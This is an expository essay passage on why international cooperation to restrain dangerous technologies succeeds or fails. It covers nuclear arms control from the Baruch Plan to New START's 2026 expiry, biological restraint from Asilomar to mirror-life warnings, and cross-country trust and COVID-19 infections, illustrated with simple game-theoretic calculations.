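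Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, concluded that the failure was overdetermined, meaning that several causes were each probably enough to produce it. One was a conflict between transparency and security, an idea they take from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. Let *a* be the least access that inspectors need to catch a cheat, and *b* the most access that a country can allow without exposing itself to attack. A deal is possible only if

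*a* ≤ *b*.

In 1946 no such level of access existed, because any access thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Stalin like a threat to his country's survival.

American leaders also felt little urgency. One war plan assumed their nuclear monopoly would probably last until 1956. A popular joke in Washington held that the Russians couldn't deliver a bomb in a suitcase because they didn't know how to make a suitcase. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better-informed or better-organized diplomacy would have saved the Baruch Plan. They think it would have taken something drastic, such as military parity, a more accommodating successor to Stalin, or leaders who worried far more about the long run.

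Both schools can cite this episode. The scientists understood the danger well, but Stalin did not seem to fear an arms race and the Americans expected to win one. Trust was falling, the incentives to cooperate were poor and nobody could agree on how to check compliance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that researchers tend to draw cautionary lessons from the plan's failure. They are right to be cautious, but the plan lacked every condition for success, so we can't tell from its failure which of them was necessary.

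### After the missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba, and for two weeks the two countries were close to war. John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev had to negotiate through messages that took hours to send, decode and translate. In June 1963 their governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link, the *hotline*. This was about as easy as cooperation gets. Each side gained by being able to explain itself in a crisis, the link cost very little, and neither could profit by cheating. (The US-China channel for AI incidents, which a later section covers, rests on the same idea.)

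The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed that August, was harder to reach. They had been negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests since 1958. Tests in the air, in space or under water leave traces that other countries can detect from a distance, but with the instruments of the time, an underground test could be mistaken for an earthquake. The Americans wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, but Khrushchev would accept only two or three. So the governments banned the tests they could detect from a distance, but not underground tests.

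The crisis probably pushed both leaders toward agreement by showing them the danger more vividly than a briefing could. But it did not settle their argument over inspections, which the treaty avoided. As Downs and colleagues define depth, the treaty was deep on fallout but shallow on the arms race, since it ended American, Soviet and British tests in the open air while all three countries kept testing underground.

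Better verification was not enough to secure a comprehensive test ban either. A worldwide network of some 300 stations and laboratories now monitors for underground explosions, but the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has never taken effect, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 allowed the five countries that had tested nuclear weapons by the end of 1966 to keep them for the time being. The other members promised never to acquire any and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear materials. In return they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of good-faith talks on disarmament. The superpowers agreed on this easily because neither wanted more nuclear states, even among its own allies. For many of the others it was an assurance game, in which a country could safely do without the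 bomb if its neighbors did too. Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, though part of the reason is that the United States promised to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan. The inspectors missed a secret program in Iraq that came to light only after the 1991 Gulf War.

In May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the first agreements to limit the superpowers' own arsenals. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each country to two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, with up to 100 interceptors per site. A five-year interim agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles.

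### Where the idea came from

The ABM Treaty rests on the strange idea that two rival countries may both be safer if they leave their own cities undefended. If each can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, neither has a reason to strike first. A missile defense weakens the other side's ability to retaliate, so the other side builds more missiles to get through it.

Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, argued that American strategists and scientists worked this out, that the American government chose their ideas as the basis for negotiation, and that the ideas then reached Soviet experts and officials and ended up in the treaty. He thought such theories mattered a great deal because there had been no nuclear war to learn from, so leaders had to base their expectations on abstract models.

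The main difference from Haas's account of the ozone talks is that this network began inside one country. It was also not very united. Adler described it as several factions that shared some common ground against their rivals, which fits poorly with Cross's hypothesis that cohesive expert networks have more influence.

There is some good evidence that ideas spread. Soviet and American scientists had discussed arms control since 1957 at the Pugwash conferences, a series of private meetings. When Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary, argued against missile defenses to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in June 1967, Kosygin angrily rejected the argument. He thought that defending one's people was moral and that the offensive missiles were the problem. Five years later, his government signed a treaty based on McNamara's argument.

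But the American program had also advanced in those five years. In 1969 the US Senate approved a missile defense by a single vote, and Soviet planners had reason to fear that it would be better than theirs. A government that wants to stop its rival's program will readily adopt an argument for stopping both. The signature alone can't show whether Moscow had been persuaded by that argument or only wanted to stop the American program.

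Skeptics can explain the 1972 agreements without any spread of ideas, because three material conditions had changed since the Baruch Plan.

*Parity.* In 1962 the United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. By 1972 the Soviets had more land-based missile launchers, so they could accept a freeze without making their inferiority permanent.

*Cost.* Each side faced an expensive race between missiles and defenses that it didn't expect to win.

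*Satellites.* The United States recovered its first pictures from a spy satellite in August 1960, and the Soviet Union had its own by 1962. A missile silo takes many months to build, so a rival would probably photograph it before it held a working missile. In terms of the detection-delay formula in the first section, satellites made cheating visible before the cheater could gain much. Each government promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and not to hide weapons from them.

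These changes also eased the conflict that had defeated the Baruch Plan. Satellites lowered *a* by greatly reducing the access inspectors needed on the ground. Submarines and hundreds of hardened silos raised *b*, because even a rival that knew the silos' locations couldn't destroy enough weapons to escape retaliation.

This explanation accounts better for the timing, and also for what the agreements left out. They limited silos and radars, which satellites could photograph, but not the number of warheads on each missile, which satellites could not count. Over the next decade the two countries added thousands of warheads. But parity, cost and satellites don't explain why the two countries agreed to stay open to attack. They could have frozen their missiles and kept building defenses, which is closer to what Kosygin had wanted in 1967. Something like Adler's account seems necessary to explain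 that part of the bargain.

### What a concession can prove

A state can use satellites to count a rival's missile silos, but not to learn what the rival intends. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, asked how a state with peaceful intentions could convince a suspicious rival of them. Saying so isn't enough, because an aggressor would say the same thing. The state needs to send a *costly signal*, a concession that an aggressor would be unwilling to make.

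Suppose a state is considering giving up some weapons, and there is an even chance that its rival will respond with restraint. A peaceful state values mutual restraint at 10. An aggressive one values it at only 6, because it can get the things it wants most only by force. The state suffers the loss from its concession whether or not the rival responds, so a peaceful state will accept a loss of up to 5 and an aggressive one up to 3.

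| Cost of the concession | Would a peaceful state make it? | Would an aggressive state make it? | What the rival learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| 4 | Yes | No | The state is peaceful |
| 6 | No | No | Nothing, because nobody makes it |

A concession builds trust only if it means a loss of between 3 and 5, which is too large for an aggressive state to accept but small enough for a peaceful one. If the aggressive state valued facing an unguarded rival at 12, it would accept a loss of up to 6, and no concession that a peaceful state was willing to make would prove its intentions. Kydd's central result is that, more generally, trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

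Real signals are noisier than this. Say that Washington gives a 30 percent chance that Moscow is peaceful, and thinks that a peaceful government would make a certain concession 80 percent of the time and an aggressive one 10 percent of the time. After seeing the concession, it should raise its estimate to

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 77 percent.

Kydd applied his model to Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985. Gorbachev's early moves risked little. In August 1985 he stopped nuclear tests, but he could restart them whenever he liked, and American officials dismissed the pause as propaganda.

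The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 required larger concessions. New Paradigms Forum's *The INF Treaty’s Two Ghosts* traces the dispute to the Soviet SS-20 missiles aimed at Western Europe and NATO's 1979 decision to deploy American missiles in response. The treaty abolished all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 of them and the United States 846. Gorbachev had also dropped the long-standing demands that British and French missiles be counted and that the United States first limit its research on missile defense.

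The deal was a good but not decisive signal of peaceful Soviet intentions, because an aggressive government might have wanted it too. It removed American missiles that could hit Soviet territory within minutes, in exchange for Soviet ones that couldn't reach the United States. In January 1989 Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser to the new president, George H. W. Bush, still suspected that Gorbachev was trying to divide the Western allies.

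By then Gorbachev had announced a much more telling concession. In December 1988 he promised to cut Soviet forces by 500,000 troops and to withdraw or disband units with 10,000 tanks. An army would need tanks to invade Western Europe. In 1989 he let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall, and by the end of that year few people in Washington still thought his concessions were a trick. American beliefs changed roughly in step with how much Gorbachev gave up, as the model predicts.

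Some of Gorbachev's moves may have shown economic need more than goodwill. The Soviet economy was in trouble, and cutting the army saved money. If those savings are worth 1.5 in the example, a concession of 4 is a net loss of only 2.5, and the aggressive state will make it too. Economic need doesn't easily explain why he let Eastern Europe go, because an aggressive government would have wanted to keep the territory however badly it needed money.

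### Inspectors at the factory gate

The INF Treaty's inspections were the most intrusive the superpowers had ever accepted. Inspectors counted the missiles at the start, watched crews destroy them, and could then visit former missile sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first. For 13 years, Americans watched the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The treaty abolished the whole category of missile, which made verification easier because a single one in the wrong place would prove a violation.

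Accepting inspectors was itself a credible signal, since inspections do more harm to a government with something to hide. Stalin had refused them outright. The United States also had limits. It had asked for inspections almost anywhere but dropped the idea in August 1987, when Soviet negotiators seemed willing to agree and American officials realized how many of their own secret sites they would have to open.

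It is hard to tell whether trust or checking did more. *Trust or verification?* (Wheeler, Baker and Considine, 2016) emphasizes that Gorbachev came to see the United States differently before the treaty. His advisers influenced him, he understood that each side's fear was feeding the other's, and he built a personal relationship with Ronald Reagan. Reagan had long wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, and a scandal over secret arms sales to Iran had left his administration in need of a success. So some trust did come first, but it was between two leaders and covered a limited set of promises. Reagan's favorite Russian proverb was "trust, but verify", and neither leader relied on trust alone.

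The treaty also bears on the claim by Downs and colleagues that the Soviet Union had become a different country by the time of the deep cuts. In December 1987 the Soviet Union was still a one-party state with an army in Afghanistan and control of half of Europe. But the treaty covered only a few percent of the two arsenals, and the deep cuts came after the change that Downs and colleagues had in mind.

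Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, historians who edited a collection on the treaty, call it a decisive step toward ending the Cold War. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has roughly 12,000 today. After Bohr's warnings in 1944, it took 19 years to reach a binding treaty, 28 to limit the superpowers' main weapons and more than 40 to reduce the total number of warheads.

### How the limits ended

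Expert networks survived the Cold War better than the cooperation they supported did. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a thesis on American and Russian nuclear programs in the 1990s, reports that scientists and strategists supported joint work on arms control and nonproliferation, but that many of the projects still faltered. The two countries' arms control treaties then ended one at a time.

| Agreement | What it limited | Main means of checking | Status in late 2026 |
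|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban (1963) | Tests in the air, in space and under water | Detection from a distance | In force |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | The spread of nuclear weapons | International inspectors | In force |
| ABM Treaty (1972) | Missile defenses | Satellites | The US left in 2002 |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Ground-launched missiles of medium range | Inspectors until 2001, and satellites | Ended in 2019 |
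| New START (2010) | Deployed long-range weapons | Inspectors, data exchange and satellites | Expired in February 2026 |

In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the INF Treaty banned. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so they could not be used to settle the dispute. The United States withdrew in August 2019. China was a second motive for leaving, because it had never joined the treaty and most of its missiles were of types the treaty barred the United States from having.

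New START allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, with up to 18 inspections a year and regular data exchanges. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed. In February 2023, a year into its full-scale war in Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation, blaming American hostility. It said it would respect the limits and keep announcing missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. But it stopped sending the data the treaty required, and the United States soon withheld its own.

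As New START neared its end, Moscow offered to keep to the main limits for a while after it expired. Washington wanted a better agreement that would include China, according to *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The newspaper's source said in August that the two sides were not talking at all. Each government has its own account of who was to blame. Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva, told the state news agency that Washington wanted to be free to expand its arsenal quickly (Sputnik, *New START Treaty Not Extended*, 2026). The United States has spare warheads that it could load onto existing missiles, but so does Russia. In September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that talks should have begun "yesterday" because they would take so long (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started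 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

In November, The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) relayed a report that the three countries were discussing a joint commitment to restrict AI in their nuclear arsenals, and the American ambassador to NATO said that a new treaty with all the nuclear powers was possible (RIA Novosti's *В США допустили появление нового договора об ограничении вооружений* (2026)). On November 19, Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Their declaration, which Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives in full, sets no limits on weapons, has no timetable and does not mention AI. Putin acknowledged afterwards that nobody would have to comply with it, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release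 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

### Understanding or incentive

The three leaders also reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Croucher (2026) points out in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* that Reagan and Gorbachev agreed on the same statement in 1985. A series of treaties followed, the last of which expired nine months before the 2026 declaration. If the leaders mean what they said, their understanding of the danger has not changed, so something else must explain why the treaty limits are gone.

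They may not mean it. Signing the sentence requires no sacrifice, so by Kydd's reasoning both a peaceful government and an aggressive one would sign it. Russia signed it in January 2022, together with the United States, China, Britain and France. Seven weeks later it invaded Ukraine and made thinly veiled nuclear threats against anyone who interfered.

Even if the three governments mean it, the formula covers only part of what shared understanding requires, because they agree on the danger but not on a remedy. The United States wants China inside any new limits. China refuses to join three-way talks on cuts because its arsenal is much smaller than theirs, with about 600 warheads in 2025 compared with roughly 4,000 each for the United States and Russia. An International Crisis Group analyst told Cole (2026), in *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin’s Summit*, that at Shenzhen, China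 had avoided a negotiation it considers unfair.

The incentive to be bound has clearly weakened, and simple arithmetic shows one reason. Two rivals who each insist on matching the other can settle on any equal number. Now suppose the United States insists on matching Russia and China combined, as some American strategists want. Suppose also that Russia insists on matching the United States, Britain and France combined, which is close to its old demand that British and French weapons count. Then

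US ≥ Russia + China

Russia ≥ US + Britain + France.

Adding the two lines and canceling what appears on both sides leaves

0 ≥ China + Britain + France,

which is impossible while any of those three has a single warhead. No treaty could satisfy both demands, however well the parties trusted each other or checked.

But neither government has to make such a demand. Zaidi and Dafoe note that additional nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a country can be sure of retaliating after a first strike. A government that believes this can accept having fewer weapons than its rivals, as China did for decades, but one that believes it must match every possible combination of enemies cannot. So the incentive to accept limits depends partly on which theory of deterrence leaders believe, much as Adler argued about 1972. The governments no longer agree on how many weapons are enough, and repeating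 that nuclear war is unwinnable does not restore that agreement.

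## Restraint in biology without inspection

Unlike a missile silo, a biological weapons laboratory is hard to identify in satellite photographs because it looks much like a laboratory that makes vaccines. Governments and scientists have therefore mostly tried to restrain dangerous biology through shared norms, without inspectors. Molecular biologists followed one such norm in the 1970s, but the Soviet Union secretly broke another for about twenty years. Since 2024, scientists have been trying to establish a norm against creating organisms that nobody can make yet.

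### A pause among colleagues

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one species into another and copy it in bacteria, a technique known as *recombinant DNA*. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumors in rodents into a kind of bacteria that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria got out. In 1974 he led a US National Academy of Sciences committee on the wider problem. Its members were leading researchers in the field, according to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*. The committee asked for and got a temporary halt to the most dangerous experiments, an international conference, and an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research.

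The committee published its request in *Science* on July 26, 1974. Many scientists protested, but everybody observed the pause, the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The following February, 150 scientists from several countries met at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast, along with some lawyers and 16 journalists. Attendance was by invitation only, so most of those who judged the danger wanted to do the experiments. The organizers kept biological weapons off the agenda.

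Most participants agreed that research should resume under strict guidelines. The main principle in the National Academy of Sciences' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) is that containment should match the estimated risk. Scientists would do riskier work in more tightly sealed laboratories, with bacteria too weak to survive outside them.

NIH gave the agreement force in June 1976, about two years after Berg's letter, by making detailed guidelines a condition of its grants. University biologists usually can't run a laboratory without grants, so losing them was a serious penalty, and NIH needed no new law to impose it. Congress debated extending the rules to private companies but never did, and most companies said they would follow them anyway. In early 1979, less than three years after issuing the rules, NIH began relaxing them because years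 of experiments had caused no known harm. By the early 1980s, most of the work needed no special approval.

Nobody inspected laboratories during the pause, but it would have been hard to benefit from cheating. Academics get credit for an experiment by publishing it, and publication would have exposed the cheating. They also gave up little, since the pause lasted seven months and delayed their competitors too.

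The temptation to break the rules grew once biologists saw that the technique could make human insulin and other valuable drugs. In early 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, was racing to copy the rat insulin gene and used a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified. The researchers later destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier, but the public learned of the breach only months afterwards. One lapse doesn't prove much, but it came when biologists had more to gain, and two years earlier they had kept a stricter rule perfectly.

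### The treaty the Soviet Union broke

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons. His advisers thought such weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal and might give poorer countries a cheap substitute for one. The United States therefore gave up little when it signed the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) in 1972. The treaty, in force since 1975, bans members from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. Its preamble describes their use as "repugnant to the conscience of mankind". The treaty covers 189 countries but has no independent inspection body (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*).

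A member that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, accusing the United States of military biological work in Ukraine. Only China voted with Russia for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten Council members abstained.

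The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and then greatly expanded its weapons program. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian biotechnology organization, and the program employed tens of thousands of people at its height. Viktor Zhdanov, who had proposed the eradication of smallpox in 1958, chaired a council that oversaw the science. The people in charge were experts in infectious disease, so ignorance of the danger can't explain the violation.

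Mistrust may explain part of it, since some Soviet officials apparently believed that Nixon's renunciation was a trick and the Americans had hidden their program. Inspections might have reassured them. But complete trust in the Americans could also have tempted them to cheat, as in the ten-country prisoner's dilemma.

In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The American government suspected a weapons accident but couldn't prove it, and outsiders had no good evidence of the program's size until Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted the violation in 1992.

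From the signing to Pasechnik's defection, the cheating went on for 17 years. In the repeated ten-country game, cooperation would survive such a long delay only if

δ^17 ≥ 4/9, that is, when δ ≥ 0.953.

Few governments are that patient, and the formula also assumes that the others will punish a cheat once they find out. In this case the American and British governments mostly raised the matter with Moscow in private, partly to protect their other business with Mikhail Gorbachev. In 1992 the three countries agreed to visit each other's sites, but the visits stopped within a few years.

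### Why verification talks failed, and where they stand

From 1995 to 2001, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have required countries to declare certain laboratories and accept visits to them. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and the talks collapsed. American officials argued that the protocol would fail to catch cheats and would put defense research and companies' trade secrets at risk.

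This resembles the conflict between transparency and security that Zaidi and Dafoe found in the Baruch Plan, but it is harder to resolve in biology. Nuclear inspectors can look for a few rare materials, whereas most of what a biological weapons program needs also has ordinary medical uses. Inspectors may therefore need a lot of access to tell a weapons program from medical work, while companies and defense laboratories want to allow very little.

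False alarms are another problem. Suppose that 2 of the world's 1,000 relevant sites are illegal, and that an inspection correctly flags 80 percent of illegal sites and wrongly flags 5 percent of legal ones. The chance that a flagged site is really illegal is

(2 × 0.8) / (2 × 0.8 + 998 × 0.05) ≈ 3 percent.

Inspectors could improve on this by returning to the sites they had flagged. Supporters of the protocol also reasonably argued that even imperfect visits make a large program much harder to hide. Biopreparat might have struggled to keep its cover if foreign inspectors had visited every year.

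Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when members set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. Its chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, told delegates in August 2026 that technology may outpace the collective ability to govern it. The next day's discussion included whether "biannually" meant twice a year or every two years. By the end of the session, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 percent of a draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

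That percentage overstates how close the talks are to success. Governments can abandon the agreed passages if the whole report fails, and the draft would only create another group to discuss verification. Delegates had not settled whether future arrangements could be legally binding, a phrase the United States had questioned. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and any member can block the report because the group works by consensus. Members also disagree about exports. Some want easier access to biological materials and equipment, while others insist on the right to refuse sales that could help a weapons program, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

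The group's final session is due to run from December 7 to 11, 2026, before a full review of the treaty in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement the process "risks imploding".

The treaty has probably still done some good. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, gives it much of the credit for the fact that biological weapons did not become widespread, as many people had feared they would. But most members never wanted such weapons, so their compliance is little evidence that the treaty changed their behavior. In its hardest test, the treaty failed to restrain a powerful government that did want them.

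### A warning before anyone can build it

Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed components and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have all these molecules reversed. Immune systems recognize microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so such a bacterium might infect people, animals and plants without triggering much of an immune response. The viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might not affect it either.

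In December 2024, 38 scientists asked governments not to permit research aimed at creating mirror bacteria and asked funders not to pay for it. They published the warning in *Science* as *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), with a 299-page technical report that Zimmer (2024) described in *The New York Times*. The signers included two Nobel laureates and, as two of them later wrote for Think Global Health, some people who had spent years working toward the technology. Most had at first doubted the danger. The group thought mirror life was at least a decade away and would bring few benefits, since chemists can make useful mirror molecules without a living cell. They wanted research on mirror molecules for medicine to continue.

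Scientists had warned of the danger in the same journal in 1992, with little effect. Public funders in the United States, China and Europe later supported work toward mirror cells, and in 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a group that hoped to build them, according to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026). The 2024 warning had more influence, probably because it came with a detailed analysis and was made by the scientists best placed to build the cells. Those scientists come close to what Haas called an epistemic community.

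Scientists have since discussed the issue at conferences in California, Paris and Manchester, and the National University of Singapore planned another for autumn 2026. The table lists the main responses, as reported by Ireland, the Institut Pasteur (which hosted the Paris meeting) and the newsletter GCBR Organization Updates (2026).

| Who | Position |
|---|---|
| Signers of a statement at the Spirit of Asilomar conference, February 2025 | Nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it poses no severe risk |
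| Chair of the Institut Pasteur's ethics committee, June 2025 | Scientists should not pursue research to create it |
| Several American funders | They will not pay for attempts to create it |
| UKRI, Britain's main public research funder | Mirror biology is on its list of research with potential for misuse |
| UNESCO's bioethics committee | Countries should adopt a precautionary global moratorium |
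| The Nuclear Threat Initiative and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, 2026 | Nobody should ever create it, and countries should develop rules against it |
| British government, 2026 | It will work to identify and reduce the risks |

Only the funders on this list control anything a would-be builder needs, and their refusals don't bind other funders. By February 2026 no major scientific body had declared a moratorium. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, told Ireland he was disappointed, because he thought a rule against research that leads directly to mirror life was a simple request. In November, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026) was still explaining to officials what mirror life is. Thirty-four years after the 1992 warning, there is no binding international agreement.

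Scientists disagree more about the steps that lead up to mirror life. A mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the structure that makes proteins in cells, could make some drugs easier to produce but would also bring mirror life closer. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with "Mirror Life"* (Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel, 2025) proposes tiered oversight with "evidence gates", scientific milestones that would trigger a new assessment. This would let low-risk work proceed and restrict work on anything that can copy itself.

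The size of the danger is also uncertain. Computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria, but the evidence that immune systems would miss them is weaker, and Fady wants laboratory tests that don't involve making one. The agreement may also look broader than it is, because much of the discussion is organized through a single body, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which the people who wrote the warning use to convene meetings. The fund also supported the workshop behind the proposal for evidence gates, according to the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with 'Mirror Life'*.

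### What a builder would gain

Restraint came early here largely because it required little sacrifice. Few laboratories could hope to build a mirror bacterium, and no company was making money from one. The builders would also be in danger. A company that makes CFCs keeps the profit while people everywhere face a higher risk of skin cancer, but a government that let a mirror bacterium escape could lose its own crops and much of its own population.

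Suppose that a government values building one at 10 and would lose 100,000 if it escaped. It should refuse to build if it puts the chance of escape above

10 / 100,000, or one in 10,000.

This calculation doesn't depend on what other governments do, so it involves neither a prisoner's dilemma nor an assurance game. The government needs to understand the danger, but it doesn't need to trust anyone. In such a case, spreading knowledge can achieve most of what a treaty would, which helps explain why scientists who had wanted to build mirror bacteria changed their minds before anyone threatened them with penalties.

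But everyone able to build one has to get the calculation right. If each capable laboratory has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding that its safeguards are good enough, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 14 percent with three laboratories and 64 percent with twenty. Philosophers call this problem the *unilateralist's curse*. Relying on a norm can therefore become less safe as a technology spreads, even if nobody becomes less responsible.

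Biologists in all three cases worked under a norm against creating dangerous organisms, without international inspectors. The potential gains from breaking that norm differed greatly from case to case.

| | Recombinant DNA pause | Biological Weapons Convention | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from cheating | A few months' lead in research | A secret weapon that rivals had given up | Scientific prestige, but little else so far |
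| What would expose it | The cheat's own publications | An accident or a defector | Publication, if the builder wanted credit |
| Who could punish it | Colleagues, and funders from 1976 | The Security Council, if nobody used a veto | Some funders |
| Result | Everyone complied | The Soviet Union cheated for about twenty years | No known attempt to build it since the warning |

This pattern favors the skeptics, since the norm failed where there was most to gain. But secrecy was also greater where there was more to gain, so the comparison can't show how much each mattered. Academics have to reveal their experiments to benefit from them, while armies usually benefit more by hiding theirs. Membership in the scientific community did not remove that difference in incentives. Several Soviet scientists attended the Asilomar conference in 1975 and discussed how to prevent accidents with the new technique,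 while their government was recruiting biologists to use it for weapons.

Mirror life may not belong in the comparison yet, because nobody can build it and a promise not to is easy to keep. The warning did lead researchers to give up a long-held ambition and funders to close off a line of work. Refusing to fund the work now may also delay the day when somebody can break the promise, which is a good reason to act before there is anything to inspect. But research on synthetic cells and mirror molecules continues for good medical and scientific reasons, and it will make mirror life easier to build even if nobody intends that.

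Some way of checking may emerge by then. Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reported in November that scientists may now be able to detect mirror life. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe, a policy research institute, told Ireland that many experts at first thought self-regulation might be enough. They changed their minds when her team took them through scenarios, such as one in which political tensions lead a country to seek a new biological weapon. One idea from that work is to ban mirror cells through the Biological Weapons Convention. This would give the norm legal force, but nobody would inspect the laboratories.

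## COVID-19 and the Pandemic Agreement

By the spring of 2020 almost everybody had heard of the new coronavirus, whereas few people have heard of mirror bacteria. Governments argued about masks, lockdowns and where the virus came from, but they broadly agreed that it was dangerous, that it spread from person to person and that a vaccine would help. Shared understanding was about as widespread as it ever gets, while trust varied widely among people within a country and between governments.

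### Trust and infections in 177 countries

The best-known evidence that trust helped comes from Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, published in the medical journal *The Lancet*. They investigated why some countries had far more infections than others between January 2020 and September 2021. Their estimates ranged from 1 infection per 1,000 people in China to 988 in Afghanistan, with a world average of 433.

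They first adjusted for differences that governments can do little about in a crisis. For infections, they adjusted for the seasons, altitude, population density, income per person and the number of local bat species that carry related viruses (a rough proxy for earlier exposure). For the share of infected people who died, they adjusted mainly for age, but also for obesity, smoking, air pollution and some diseases. They then compared the adjusted rates with 28 possible explanations, one at a time, including scores for pandemic preparedness, hospital beds, health spending, democracy and inequality.

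They measured trust in other people with a standard World Values Survey question, using the share of each country's respondents who said that "most people can be trusted". For trust in government, they combined answers from that survey and the Gallup World Poll, and filled in missing values statistically.

| | Trust in other people | Trust in government |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the variation in infection rates it accounted for | 16.5% | 7.4% |
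| Infections avoided if every country had at least Denmark's level | 40.3% (range 24.3 to 51.4) | 12.9% (range 5.7 to 17.8) |
| Link with the share of infected people who died | None found | None found |
| Link with vaccination in richer countries | More trust, more vaccination | More trust, more vaccination |

A cut of 40.3 percent would have lowered the world average from 433 infections per 1,000 people to about 259. The preparedness scores, by contrast, had no meaningful link with infections or deaths. WUKY's radio interview with Bollyky, *One way to fight the pandemic?* (2022), uses the example of Vietnam, which did well although experts had not thought it especially prepared.

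An effect that large is plausible because infections multiply. If each infected person infects 1.2 others in one country and 1.1 in another, then a single case leads to about 6.2 new cases in the tenth round of infection in the first country and 2.6 in the second. A slightly more careful population can therefore end up with far fewer infections, but so can a population with slightly better luck in its weather or visitors. About 61 percent of the variation between countries remained unexplained.

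### What the association might mean

Bollyky and colleagues warned that they had not designed their study to identify causes. They tested each explanation separately, so they couldn't tell how much trust mattered when other factors were held constant. Low trust in other people went along with corruption and income inequality, so trust may partly be a proxy for honest government. But a standard index of government effectiveness had no significant link with infections, which is hard to explain if trust is only a proxy for competence.

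Another problem is that some of the surveys date from as late as 2021, by which time people may have trusted their governments more because those governments had handled the virus well. It was similarly unclear in the laboratory studies whether trust produces good institutions or results from them.

It is also unclear what trusting people did differently. They got vaccinated more, but the link between trust and infections was already there in the first ten months, before vaccines were widely available. Smartphone data showed that people in less corrupt countries cut their movements more, but the study reported no such result for trust. Perhaps trusting people wore masks or avoided crowded rooms, which phones don't record, but without evidence of that, the 40 percent estimate lacks a clear mechanism for most of 2020.

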